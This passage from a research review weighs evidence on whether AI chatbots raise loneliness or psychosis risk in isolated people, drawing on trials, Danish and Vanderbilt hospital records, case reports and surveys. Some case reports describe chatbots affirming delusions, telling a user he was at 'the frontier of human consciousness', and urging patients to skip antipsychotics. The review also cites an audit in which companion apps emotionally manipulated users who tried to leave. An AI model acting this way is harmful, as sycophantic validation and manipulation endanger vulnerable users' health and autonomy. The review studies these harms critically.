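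Fang and colleagues did not report whether the association between time spent with the chatbot and loneliness was stronger in people who were lonely or isolated at the start, though they collected the data needed to test this. The result would only be suggestive, because participants chose how long to talk, but it would address the common worry about isolated heavy users more directly than anything in the paper.

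Kirk and colleagues also measured loneliness and network size before their trial began. In their main results they combined the two into a single social health score, and they did not report separate effects for isolated people. Warmer chatbots made no detectable difference to social health on average, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10 standard deviations. If warmth harmed only the most isolated tenth of participants and did not affect the rest, then given that interval, the harm to that tenth could not have been much more than 0.2 standard deviations. The harm could have been larger only if warmer chatbots slightly helped everyone else.

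The trial suggests that people respond differently. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose or fell over the month. In 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, a pattern the researchers regard as a sign of dependence. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more fell into this group. When the warm chatbot also discussed emotional topics and the cold one discussed politics, it was one more for every 11. Random fluctuations would put some people in each group but wouldn't explain why the pattern was more common with warm chatbots. Comparing these participants' social ties with everyone else's would show whether isolated people are more prone to it.

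Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial adds only the indirect finding that initial loneliness did not predict how humanlike people found the chatbot.

### Whether the most isolated users account for the harm

In their discussion, Fang and colleagues wrote that the negative effects of chatbots were more pronounced in people with traits associated with social isolation. Participants with a stronger tendency towards attachment, and those who avoided their emotions, were lonelier after four weeks than others who had started out equally lonely. This doesn't establish that chatbots affected them more, because everyone in the trial used one and people with these traits might have become lonelier anyway.

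The traits are also poor indicators of isolation. The attachment questionnaire covers comfort with closeness, confidence in relying on others and fear of abandonment, and a married person with many friends could score high on all three.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025), a companion project by OpenAI and MIT, examined ordinary use of ChatGPT by analysing more than 3 million conversations and surveying more than 4,000 users. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. However, heavy use is not a reliable sign that someone has few people to talk to, since network size had almost no association with intensity of use in the Character.AI survey (0.01).

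A harm confined to severely isolated people would be hard to detect in any of these studies. If network scores in the Character.AI survey followed a bell curve, about 60 of the 1,131 participants had nobody to confide in, and perhaps ten of those used chatbots mainly for companionship. By the same reasoning, about 90 people in the trial by Fang and colleagues began below the Lubben cut-off for isolation, or roughly ten in each of the nine groups. Chatbots could have had a large effect on these people without noticeably changing the overall results.

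Researchers could get a larger sample of isolated people by analysing two existing trials together. Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues both measured isolation with the six-question Lubben scale, and their month-long trials had about 3,000 participants in total. If about 9% of participants in each trial were isolated, a joint analysis would include about 270 isolated people. The trials varied different features of the chatbot, so researchers would have to estimate the effects separately before combining them. Neither trial randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot, so a joint analysis could only show whether some kinds of chatbot are worse for isolated people than others.

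Nobody has shown that the same chatbot use does more damage to isolated people's loneliness or general well-being. The trials suggest that any difference is small among the kind of people who join online studies, and the only clear interaction in the Character.AI survey is in the opposite direction. It is reasonable to expect little extra harm for someone who has one or two confidants and talks to a chatbot for a few minutes a day, but there is too little evidence to expect the same for someone who has nobody and talks to a chatbot for half the night.

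The studies provide even less evidence about psychosis, because none of them measured psychotic symptoms. The closest evidence is in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, which includes Character.AI users' comments about how chatbots had affected them. One user recalled an attachment that had grown to "a borderline delusional level", in which the characters seemed more real and sentient than their makers intended. Another, who mentioned being married with a family, said they often had trouble separating reality from the virtual world.

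## Psychotic symptoms among chatbot users: patient records, case reports and a risk survey

Doctors have treated patients whose delusions grew while they used chatbots heavily, and two research teams have counted such patients in hospital records. Neither team measured isolation. Case reports include more detail about patients' social lives, but each covers only one person. A survey of young Americans found that those with more psychotic experiences were more likely to think of a chatbot as a friend, but it did not report on isolation either.

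### Danish psychiatric records

Two years after Østergaard suggested that chatbots might feed delusions, he and two colleagues looked for cases in the psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2025) reports their search of 10.7 million clinical notes on 53,974 patients who had been in contact with the service between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each that ChatGPT had supplied at their request, and found 181 notes on 126 patients.

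Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read these notes independently, looking for signs that chatbot use might be contributing to a patient's symptoms, and settled disagreements by discussion. Their instructions gave examples, such as a chatbot stimulating mania, helping someone with an eating disorder count calories, or answering questions about suicide methods. They judged the notes of 38 patients, about one in 1,400 of those in the service, to be compatible with harm.

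Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 of the 38 patients. Another six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. The other 16 fell into seven categories, including mania, obsessions and depression, with fewer than five patients in each. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing any case in detail, so readers can't judge how convincing the cases are.

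The standard for harm was low. A chatbot only had to contribute "potentially", and the instructions listed a delusion about the chatbot as an example. A man who believed that ChatGPT was spying on him could therefore have qualified, even if he would have had a similar delusion about his television without chatbots.

Olsen and colleagues also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to learn about their illness, talk through problems or interpret their symptoms. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. Clinicians have more reason to record problems than benefits, so the notes probably understate helpful use. The researchers did not measure isolation. Loneliness appears in their results only among the constructive uses, which included turning to chatbots for company.

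### First episodes at Vanderbilt

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Clinicians there had noticed more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The researchers searched for AI-related keywords in the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes and removed chance matches, leaving 73 patients.

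The raters judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of them, whose condition the paper calls "AI psychosis". Another 17 had used AI for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes. The last 28 had delusions that featured AI, but their notes didn't mention chatbot use. The raters agreed on 86.1% of their classifications, and a third researcher decided the rest.

| | Use seemed to worsen psychosis | Neutral use | Delusion about AI, no recorded use |
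|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (60.7%) | 3 (17.6%) | 8 (28.6%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57.1%) | 14 (82.4%) | 22 (78.6%) |
| History of psychiatric medication | 25 (89.3%) | 16 (94.1%) | 24 (85.7%) |

First episodes were significantly more common in the first group than in either of the other two. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. This is plausible, since people may be easier to sway while a delusion is still forming than after they have held it for years.

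The difference could also come from what clinicians asked about and wrote in their notes. A psychiatrist who meets a patient for the first time takes a full history and may well ask what the patient has been doing online. Neutral uses, such as looking up recipes, are more likely to come up with a patient the clinician has seen for years, who is well past a first episode. Age may matter too, because first episodes usually happen to young people, who also use chatbots more. With only 17 neutral users to compare against, the researchers could not have adjusted for many such factors.

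Few of these patients had been mentally well before. Only three of the 28 in the first group had never taken psychiatric medication. At least 14 of the 17 having a first episode had therefore taken it, presumably for other conditions.

Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 patients by the role the chatbot seemed to have played, using categories that Flathers, Roux and Torous proposed. They classed it as an amplifier, which worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas, in 18 cases (64.3%). They classed it as the object of the delusion in six cases and as a catalyst, which sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person, in three. One case fitted none of the categories.

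The Vanderbilt raters found no cases of the remaining role, co-author, in which user and chatbot develop a harmful story together over many messages. This is surprising, because chatbots did that in the chat histories of people with delusions. The most likely reason is that the raters read clinicians' notes, not the conversations. A rater can't tell from a note that a patient "talks to ChatGPT about his mission" whether the patient or the chatbot thought of the mission.

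Of the 28 cases, 24 entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues connect this with the model's sycophancy but acknowledge that they cannot show a causal link. A little over half of the study period came after the release, so about 16 cases would have come after it if they were spread evenly. Growth in chatbot use and in clinicians' awareness could easily account for the other eight.

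The study did not measure isolation. The published characteristics cover age, sex, ethnicity, diagnosis and treatment history, but not whether patients lived alone, had a partner or saw friends.

### Four patients

Case reports contain some of this missing detail. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who started using GPT-4o after a long stretch on call. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could not replace him but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with him.

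*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old patient who had delusions before his chatbot use became heavy. He had withdrawn socially and believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After he started antipsychotic medication, he began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot he called Noah and described as "the only person that understands me". Noah agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses.

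In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. It told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She developed grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Doctors later diagnosed her with bipolar disorder.

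The fourth patient, a man in his 30s, had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms with other drugs. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a transcript of his subsequent conversation with ChatGPT. The chatbot advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". It played down the possibility of mania even after he reached hospital, and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed.

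| Patient | Contact with people | Sleep | Drugs and stimulants | Earlier mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26 | Not described | A "36-hour sleep deficit", then another sleepless night | Prescribed methylphenidate | Depression, anxiety, ADHD |
| Man, 19 | Withdrawn before heavy use, then alone most evenings | Not described | None mentioned | Social anxiety |
| Girl, 13 | Lonely, with a history of bullying | Total insomnia for a week | Highly caffeinated energy drinks | Anxiety, low mood, suicidal thoughts |
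| Man, 30s | Had a partner and a friend who brought him to hospital | About 5 hours in six nights | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol | None |

Each of these patients had at least one other plausible cause for their psychosis. Shah and Morrin consider drugs the more likely cause in their patient and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The girl probably also had a viral infection, and mood disorders ran in her family.

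Three of the four had barely slept. Lack of sleep can trigger mania in people prone to it, and mania keeps people awake, so it is hard to say which came first. The girl recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to her "replacement friend". A chatbot might therefore do harm by being available all night, whatever it says. Living alone could add to this risk, since nobody else would notice that the person was still awake.

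Two of the reports mention isolation or loneliness, but neither shows how much it contributed. Aquilina lists loneliness among the girl's vulnerabilities, but loneliness is a feeling and doesn't show how many people she saw. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a young man who did withdraw from other people, but he was already becoming ill, so the withdrawal was probably an early symptom. His delusions weakened over about three months as he went to more in-person groups and used the chatbot less, but he had also switched to injected medication that he could not skip, so his improvement doesn't show what isolation had contributed.

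Pierre and colleagues suggest that immersion in chatbots "at the exclusion of human interaction" may be a warning sign, and cite their case in support. They do not say how much time the woman spent with other people, so their suggestion goes beyond their evidence.

The man in his 30s is a counterexample. He had a partner, friends and family who disagreed with him. He later wrote that he had ignored all of them, as well as his doctors. Their objections did not weaken his delusions, but his partner and friend got him to an emergency department after about a week.

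### A survey of young adults at risk

Psychiatric patients are already ill, so studying them cannot show how people with milder symptoms use chatbots. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific in July 2025. They excluded people who failed attention checks or skipped too many questions, leaving 952 respondents.

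Buck and Maheux measured risk with the brief Prodromal Questionnaire, named after the prodrome, the early phase before a first psychotic episode. Respondents say whether they have had each of 21 experiences, such as hearing unusual sounds or feeling suspicious of other people, and rate how distressing each one they have had is from 1 to 5. Buck and Maheux added up the ratings and counted a total of 20 or more as elevated risk, which a person could reach with four experiences rated 5. In the sample, 28% met this threshold.

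That is far more people than will ever develop psychosis. The questionnaire screens for people whom a clinician should interview, and only the interview can establish that someone is at clinical high risk. *Measurement Invariance of Psychotic-Like Symptoms as Measured With the Prodromal Questionnaire* notes that suitable cut-offs vary widely with the purpose. *Screening of the college students at clinical high risk for psychosis* reports that a cut-off of 24 in Chinese outpatients identified 82.0% of those at high risk but also flagged 53.2% of those who were not.

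Suppose that 5% of young adults (an invented figure) would meet the clinical criteria for high risk, and that the questionnaire identifies 82% of them. Of every 1,000 people surveyed, 280 would score above the cut-off, as in this sample, but only 41 of those, about one in seven, would meet the criteria. Most people who meet the criteria don't develop a psychotic disorder in the next few years. The elevated-risk group is best understood as young people with distressing psychotic experiences, some of whom may simply be anxious or depressed.

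About 90% of this group had used generative AI, compared with 88% of the low-risk group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table compares the users in each group.

| | Low risk (605 users) | Elevated risk (241 users) | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 (1.71 to 3.83) |
| Starts six or more conversations a day | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 (1.36 to 3.25) |
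| Used one on the day of the survey | 30.5% | 42.7% | 1.70 (1.25 to 2.32) |
| Typical session over 30 minutes | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32 (0.84 to 2.08) |
| Considers AI a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% | 3.08 (2.24 to 4.24) |
| Considers AI a romantic partner | 2.6% | 6.6% | 2.62 (1.29 to 5.32) |
| Considers AI a friend | 28.9% | 50.6% | 2.52 (1.85 to 3.43) |
| Considers AI a companion | 33.4% | 46.9% | 1.76 (1.30 to 2.39) |

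The odds ratios exaggerate some of these differences because the answers are common. The odds ratio for considering AI a therapist was about three, but people at elevated risk were only about twice as likely to do so. The abstract also lists sessions of more than 30 minutes among the differences, but that result was not statistically significant. People at elevated risk used chatbots more often, but their sessions were not clearly longer, whereas the case reports describe very long conversations.

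Buck and Maheux also asked about 16 delusion-like experiences with AI. In the elevated-risk group, 17.0% agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them, compared with 3.1% of the low-risk group. For the statement that AI helped them make sense of secret messages meant only for them, the figures were 24.1% and 6.9%. People can agree with some of the other statements without having anything like a delusion. For example, some people believe for political reasons that AI systems are at their core an attempt by powerful people to control the world, and 14.7% of the low-risk group agreed with that statement.

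Scores on this scale correlated with scores on the risk questionnaire (0.40). Some correlation was inevitable, because both include questions about suspicion and hidden meanings. A habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements would also raise both scores. That habit might explain why risk was associated with every motive for using AI that the survey measured, even automating tasks (0.15), though the association with seeking emotional support was stronger (0.33).

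Buck and Maheux acknowledge that they cannot tell whether symptoms lead to chatbot use or the reverse. They suggest that young people at risk may turn to chatbots to make up for unsatisfying relationships. Isolation could therefore be a confounder, but they report no measure of loneliness or isolation that could be used to check this.

### Missed cases and mistaken ones

Østergaard believes that the Danish search found only a small share of the harm. Nobody had routinely asked patients about chatbots, so a case entered the records only if the patient or a relative mentioned chatbot use and a clinician chose to write it down. The search would also have missed notes that mentioned only Replika or "an AI".

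Even interested clinicians seem to hear little about their patients' chatbot use. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports on 97 responses from early 2026. Only a third of mental health professionals in the survey had encountered patients using AI for their mental health. Yet Shah and Morrin cite a survey in which more than a third of British adults had used a chatbot for this purpose. If patients use chatbots at a similar rate, nearly every clinician has treated some who do. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use these systems, points out that patients who mention a chatbot may still not share what they discussed with it.

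Isolated people are probably the easiest to miss, as with psychosis in general. The girl's parents found her messages after they confiscated her phone, the 19-year-old's parents told his doctors about his secrecy, and the man in his 30s came to hospital with his partner and a friend. Patients in the published cases may therefore be less isolated than the people chatbots harm, and a record search could miss a link with isolation even if isolation greatly increased the risk.

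Clinicians can also blame a chatbot for an illness that would have happened anyway. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, co-wrote the report on the 26-year-old woman. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Sarma describes a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are an early sign of mania but don't cause it, and heavy chatbot use may be a similar sign. Sarma adds that a chatbot might instead make an episode worse or bring it on sooner.

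A delusion about AI is weak evidence that AI contributed to it. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* cites evidence that technology-related delusions are now common and may be increasing. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes some patients in the same group who felt that social media platforms or their phones were reading their thoughts. At Vanderbilt, the number of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use equalled the number whose chatbot use seemed to have made them worse. Some of those with no recorded use may have used chatbots without telling anyone, so this group could include both missed cases of harm from chatbots and cases that a less careful study would have wrongly attributed to them.

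The 26-year-old woman had a second episode three months after the first, when she had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted her stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. ChatGPT had by then switched to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", so her case is a rare chance to see what happened when the chatbot agreed less. The delusions about her brother returned anyway, largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports a more coincidental role for chatbots. But they had also read the logs from before her first admission and concluded that the chatbot had helped to form the delusions then. Both could be true, since delusions formed with a chatbot's help might later return without it.

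Publicity makes both problems harder to judge. Mentions of harmful use in the Danish records increased over time, and NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* reports that Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. This awareness helps clinicians find real cases, but it also encourages them to see a chatbot's influence where there is none.

Under-detection and over-attribution can occur together, because one concerns how many cases reach the records and the other concerns what caused them. The 38 Danish cases are therefore compatible with very different true totals. If chatbots contributed to half of the 38, and clinicians recorded only one in ten of the cases to which chatbots contributed, the true number would be 190. If chatbots contributed to a quarter of the 38, and clinicians recorded half of such cases, it would be 19.

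### Why these counts give no risk per user

The risk per user is the number of people harmed divided by the number who used chatbots, but the record studies divide by the number of patients. If 10,000 of the Danish patients used chatbots, the 11 with delusions would be 110 per 100,000 users, but if 40,000 did, the figure would be about 28. Olsen and colleagues also warn against reading their results as a rate, because nobody had systematically asked patients about chatbots and the search used a narrow set of terms.

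Bergson and colleagues give a prevalence of 0.013%, which is 28 divided by the number of people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt. They say this converges with OpenAI's estimate of how many weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two figures measure different things in different populations. Most of the Vanderbilt patients never had psychosis, so the share among patients with psychosis must be higher. The share among the general public is presumably much lower.

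Even an accurate risk per user would not show that chatbots cause psychosis, because some users would fall ill regardless. At the rate in the EU-GEI study, about 210 of every million adults who use chatbots would develop psychosis each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have delusions about their chatbot. To estimate an effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who used chatbots less or not at all, and none of these studies did.

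About 80% of people with psychosis are lonely, by the estimate mentioned earlier, so finding the same rate among patients with AI-associated psychosis would not distinguish them from other patients. To link isolation to the harm, researchers would have to show that it was more common among these patients than among people with psychosis who used chatbots without apparent harm. The Vanderbilt study had only 17 such people. If half of them were isolated, about 90% of the 28 harmed patients would have to be isolated for researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

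## Which populations face the highest risk

No study gives the risk of psychosis per chatbot user, so nobody can rank groups by how often chatbots make their members psychotic. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 articles on these harms, of which only seven were about AI psychosis. A rougher ranking has to combine how common psychosis was in each group before chatbots, how much its members use chatbots for company, how isolated they are, and whether anyone has reported harm among them.

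In the table, "measured" means researchers have studied the quantity in the group itself, though not always well. "Inferred" means weaker evidence, or evidence about similar people, suggests an answer. "Unknown" means there is almost no evidence.

| Group | Psychosis before chatbots | Use for company or support | Isolation | Harm from chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late teens and twenties | Measured: high, especially in men | Measured: the highest of any adult age group | Inferred: often lonely, less often isolated | Inferred: from case reports and hospital records |
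| In or near a first episode | Measured: very high | Measured: frequent, in one screening survey | Measured: less contact than other people | Inferred: from case reports and hospital records |
| Established psychotic disorder | Measured: relapse is common | Unknown | Measured: high | Inferred: from case reports and hospital records |
| Migrants and minorities with few neighbours of their background | Measured: high in some cities | Inferred: from national figures by ethnicity | Inferred: from the ethnic density effect | Unknown |
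| Older people living alone | Inferred: from Swedes without a partner or children | Inferred: very low, as among all over-65s | Inferred: living alone is only a rough sign | Unknown |
| Autistic people | Measured: high | Unknown | Inferred: many have small networks | Unknown |
| Socially anxious people | Unknown | Inferred: chatbots may feel easier than people | Inferred: many avoid company | Inferred: from one survey, and not for psychosis |

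No group is marked "measured" in the last column, because nobody has compared how often psychosis develops among the group's chatbot users with how often it develops among similar people who don't use chatbots.

### Late teens and twenties

Young adults have both a high incidence of psychosis and the heaviest companion-style use of chatbots. At the rates Jongsma and colleagues found, about one man in 1,600 and one woman in 3,700 aged 18 to 24 develop psychosis each year. The best figures on use come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which describes a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* breaks down use by purpose.

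| Age | Any chatbot use | Emotional support or advice | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 66% | 20% | 7% |
| 30 to 49 | 61% | 13% | 6% |
| 50 to 64 | 42% | 4% | 2% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 2% | 1% |

People in their thirties and forties use chatbots for companionship almost as often as people in their twenties, but fewer of them develop psychosis.

Surveys with broader questions report more AI use. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research group at Elon University, reported that 27% of American adults who are online have significant social or emotional interactions with AI. Among adults under 50 the figure was almost 40%, according to Newsday, but the survey counted entertainment and relationship advice as well as companionship. Figures for mental health advice are lower. Gavin's *AI and psychosis* cites data from the research institute RAND showing that 13% of Americans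 aged 12 to 21 used AI for such advice, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21. By November 2025, RAND's figure for adolescents and young adults had risen from 13% to 19%, according to AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots*.

Young adults often report loneliness, but many live with parents, a partner or flatmates, so loneliness doesn't reliably indicate how isolated they are. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field* (2026) cites research in which lonely young people were more likely than others to use AI for social and emotional support. This finding doesn't establish that chatbots are more likely to harm them.

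Many of the patients in the hospital records and case reports are young, but we would expect this even if chatbots were harmless, because young people develop psychosis more often and use chatbots more. Stephan Taylor, a psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, told Gavin he was especially concerned about isolated young people who think of a chatbot as their only friend. He had heard of cases in which a chatbot triggered psychosis but had not treated one.

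### People in or near a first episode

People whom specialist clinics judge to be at clinical high risk are the most likely to have a first episode of psychosis soon. *Transition to psychosis in randomized clinical trials* pooled 44 observational studies of such people and estimated that 8.1% developed psychosis within six months, 13.8% within a year and 17.4% within two years. The one-year figure is more than 600 times the rate among adults in general. The risk seems greatest soon after someone reaches a clinic, but it persists. *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis* cites an estimate of 25% at three years.

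These figures apply to people a clinician has assessed, not to everyone who scores high on a screening questionnaire. The best available evidence on companion-style use near a first episode is the survey by Buck and Maheux, in which young adults at elevated risk more often considered AI a friend.

The Vanderbilt records also provide some of the most direct evidence of harm in this group, although differences in what clinicians wrote down could explain it.

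A chatbot could make the illness worse or delay treatment for someone already in a first episode of psychosis, though this wouldn't count as a new case. Half of the patients in the EU-GEI study reached services within eight weeks of their first symptoms, while a quarter took 35 weeks or more. A chatbot could lengthen that delay by reassuring someone or shorten it by urging them to see a doctor. Which happens more often is unknown.

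### People with an established psychotic disorder

For people who already have a psychotic disorder, the main concern is relapse. In a 2012 review, Alvarez-Jimenez and colleagues estimated that 28% of patients relapse within a year of treatment for a first episode. Because this risk is so high, even a weak effect from chatbots would matter. If chatbot use raised the risk by a tenth, about three more of every 100 patients who used them would relapse.

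Stopping antipsychotic medication is one of the best-established causes of relapse, so a chatbot that encourages it could do serious harm without strengthening any delusion. The clearest example is the 19-year-old whose chatbot, Noah, encouraged him to skip doses. Friends' usual checks on an odd belief would do little to protect him unless somebody also noticed that he had stopped taking his tablets.

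Many patients see very few people. In a letter summarised in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, Keshavan and colleagues (2026) include socially isolated patients among those most vulnerable to harm from chatbots. This is expert opinion, and nobody knows how many patients use chatbots for company. Some seem to benefit, like the patients in the Danish records who used chatbots constructively.

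### Migrants and minorities with few neighbours of their background

The incidence of psychosis in minorities varies widely with where they live. *The incidence of psychotic disorders among migrants and minority ethnic groups* reports rates from 12.2 per 100,000 a year in Valencia to 82.5 in Paris. Minorities had 2.47 times the rate of the local majority in Paris, but 0.70 times in Valencia (confidence interval 0.32 to 1.53). Differences between groups within a city can be even larger. *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* cites an earlier study in south London that found 140.8 cases per 100,000 among Black Caribbean residents and 20.2 among White British residents.

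Within a city, the ethnic density effect suggests that the risk is greatest where few neighbours share a person's background. Living in such an area is indirect evidence of isolation. So is migrating without relatives, because someone who arrived alone may have married or made friends since. In *Family networks during migration and risk of non-affective psychosis*, a study of 838,717 migrants to Sweden, about two-thirds had arrived without relatives. All the migrants together had 89.9 new cases of non-affective psychosis per 100,000 a year.

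No survey has measured chatbot use in neighbourhoods where a minority group makes up a small share of residents. The closest figures are national ones for the United States, in *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

| Use | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or advice | 7% | 13% | 15% | 17% |
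| Companionship | 2% | 7% | 5% | 9% |

Age probably explains part of the gap, since White Americans are older on average. The figures also don't show who migrated or who lives nearby. The figures for Asian adults cover only English speakers, so they leave out the migrants who may have the fewest people to talk to.

A chatbot could be unusually useful to migrants who speak little Swedish. They can practise it without embarrassment, get help with a letter to a landlord, or chat in a first language that nobody else in town speaks. If language barriers contribute to psychosis, as the later EU-GEI results suggest, this help might even reduce the risk, though nobody has tested that.

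### Older people living alone

Older people living alone are often isolated but have little exposure to chatbots. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, only 1% of Americans over 65 used chatbots for companionship, and 30% had heard nothing about them. Distrust may keep some away. AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* found that 68% of adults over 50 worry that AI could reduce meaningful human interaction. But non-users of all ages most often cited lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots.

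Low exposure matters because psychosis can also begin in old age. Stafford, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *The Incidence of Nonaffective, Nonorganic Psychotic Disorders in Older People*, followed 3 million people in Sweden from their 60th birthday and found 37.7 new cases per 100,000 a year. The risk was 1.86 times as high in people without a partner as in those with one, and 2.41 times as high in people without children as in parents who had not lost a child. Neither measure shows who lived alone. Long-standing symptoms or an unsociable temperament could also have made some people less likely to marry or have children decades earlier.

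The Swedish rate is hard to compare with the EU-GEI rates, which stop at age 64 and include psychosis in mania and depression. The Swedish rate may be too high, because some patients could have first fallen ill before the registers began or have had early dementia. It may also be too low, because isolated older people are less likely to see a doctor.

Fortune (2025) cites a University of Michigan poll in which 37% of older adults had felt a lack of companionship. It also describes Brenda Lam, who finds a chatbot's replies encouraging when friends are busy. Lam has family and friends close by, so people who have nobody may not get the same benefit. The few small trials in older adults are too imprecise to settle the question.

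Some products may also exploit older users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which emotionally manipulated people who tried to leave, for example with messages suggesting that the chatbot would suffer from neglect. It argues that older people who no longer have relatives or pets to care for may be especially susceptible, which is plausible, but the audit did not test this.

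### Autistic and socially anxious people

In a 2015 Swedish study, Selten and colleagues found that autistic young people without an intellectual disability had more than five times the odds of non-affective psychosis. Some of this excess may come from misdiagnosis, because clinicians can mistake signs of one condition for the other. There are no good figures on how many autistic people use chatbots for company or how this use affects them.

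A chatbot may appeal to socially anxious people because it can't visibly disapprove. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, surveyed 73 Belgian psychology students who had used chatbots for mental health support. Nearly half said one reason was that talking to a chatbot was easier than talking to a person, though the survey did not measure social anxiety. If chatbots caused the slight rise in social anxiety in Hu's survey, that would be a harm, but a much less severe one than psychosis.

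### Extra cases under one assumed effect

Suppose, for illustration, that using a chatbot for companionship multiplies everyone's yearly risk of psychosis by 1.5. The true effect could be zero, and it could differ between groups. With a 1.5-fold increase, a group's extra cases per 100,000 users equal half its ordinary incidence. Multiplying that number by the share of the group who use chatbots for companionship gives the extra cases per 100,000 people in the whole group.

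| Group | Yearly cases per 100,000 without chatbots | Extra cases per 100,000 users | Share using chatbots for companionship | Extra cases per 100,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 18 to 24 | 61.0 | 30.5 | 7% | 2.1 |
| Women aged 18 to 24 | 27.0 | 13.5 | 7% | 0.9 |
| People over 60 | 37.7 | 18.9 | 1% | 0.2 |
| Minorities in Paris | 82.5 | 41.3 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Minorities in Valencia | 12.2 | 6.1 | Unknown | Unknown |
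| People at clinical high risk | 13,800 | 6,900 | Unknown | Unknown |

The same relative effect adds nearly seven times as many cases per user among minorities in Paris as among those in Valencia. Assuming a ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.5 would make every result a fifth as large without changing the order. The table is only a rough guide because it combines European psychosis rates with US usage figures, which cover slightly different ages. It also assumes that chatbot users have the same baseline risk as the rest of their group, but their baseline risk is higher if they are more isolated or already unwell.

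An older user would add more than half as many cases as a young male user, but older people as a group would add less than a tenth as many per head as young men, because far fewer of them are users. Companionship use would have to multiply an older person's risk by about 6.7 for the two groups to add the same number of cases per head. Older people's exposure could rise if relatives or care homes begin to provide chatbots as company.

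A group at very high risk can also contribute few cases because it is small. *Can We Detect the Undetected*, a study of health records, found that only 119 of 1,545 patients with first-episode psychosis (7.7%) had come to the attention of a high-risk clinic beforehand. *Only a small proportion of patients with first episode psychosis* (Ajnakina, Morgan and colleagues, 2018) found a smaller share in south London, 14 of 338 (4.1%). If clinic patients and other people used chatbots equally, and chatbot use raised risk by the same proportion in both groups, clinic patients would account for 7.7% of the extra cases. If clinic patients were twice as likely as other people to use chatbots for companionship, their share would rise to about 14%.

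About 85% of patients in both groups had early symptoms in their records, typically for around 18 months before the first episode. Most of the people closest to psychosis are therefore outside high-risk clinics, so advice about chatbots given only at those clinics would miss most of them.

### When the alternative is no conversation

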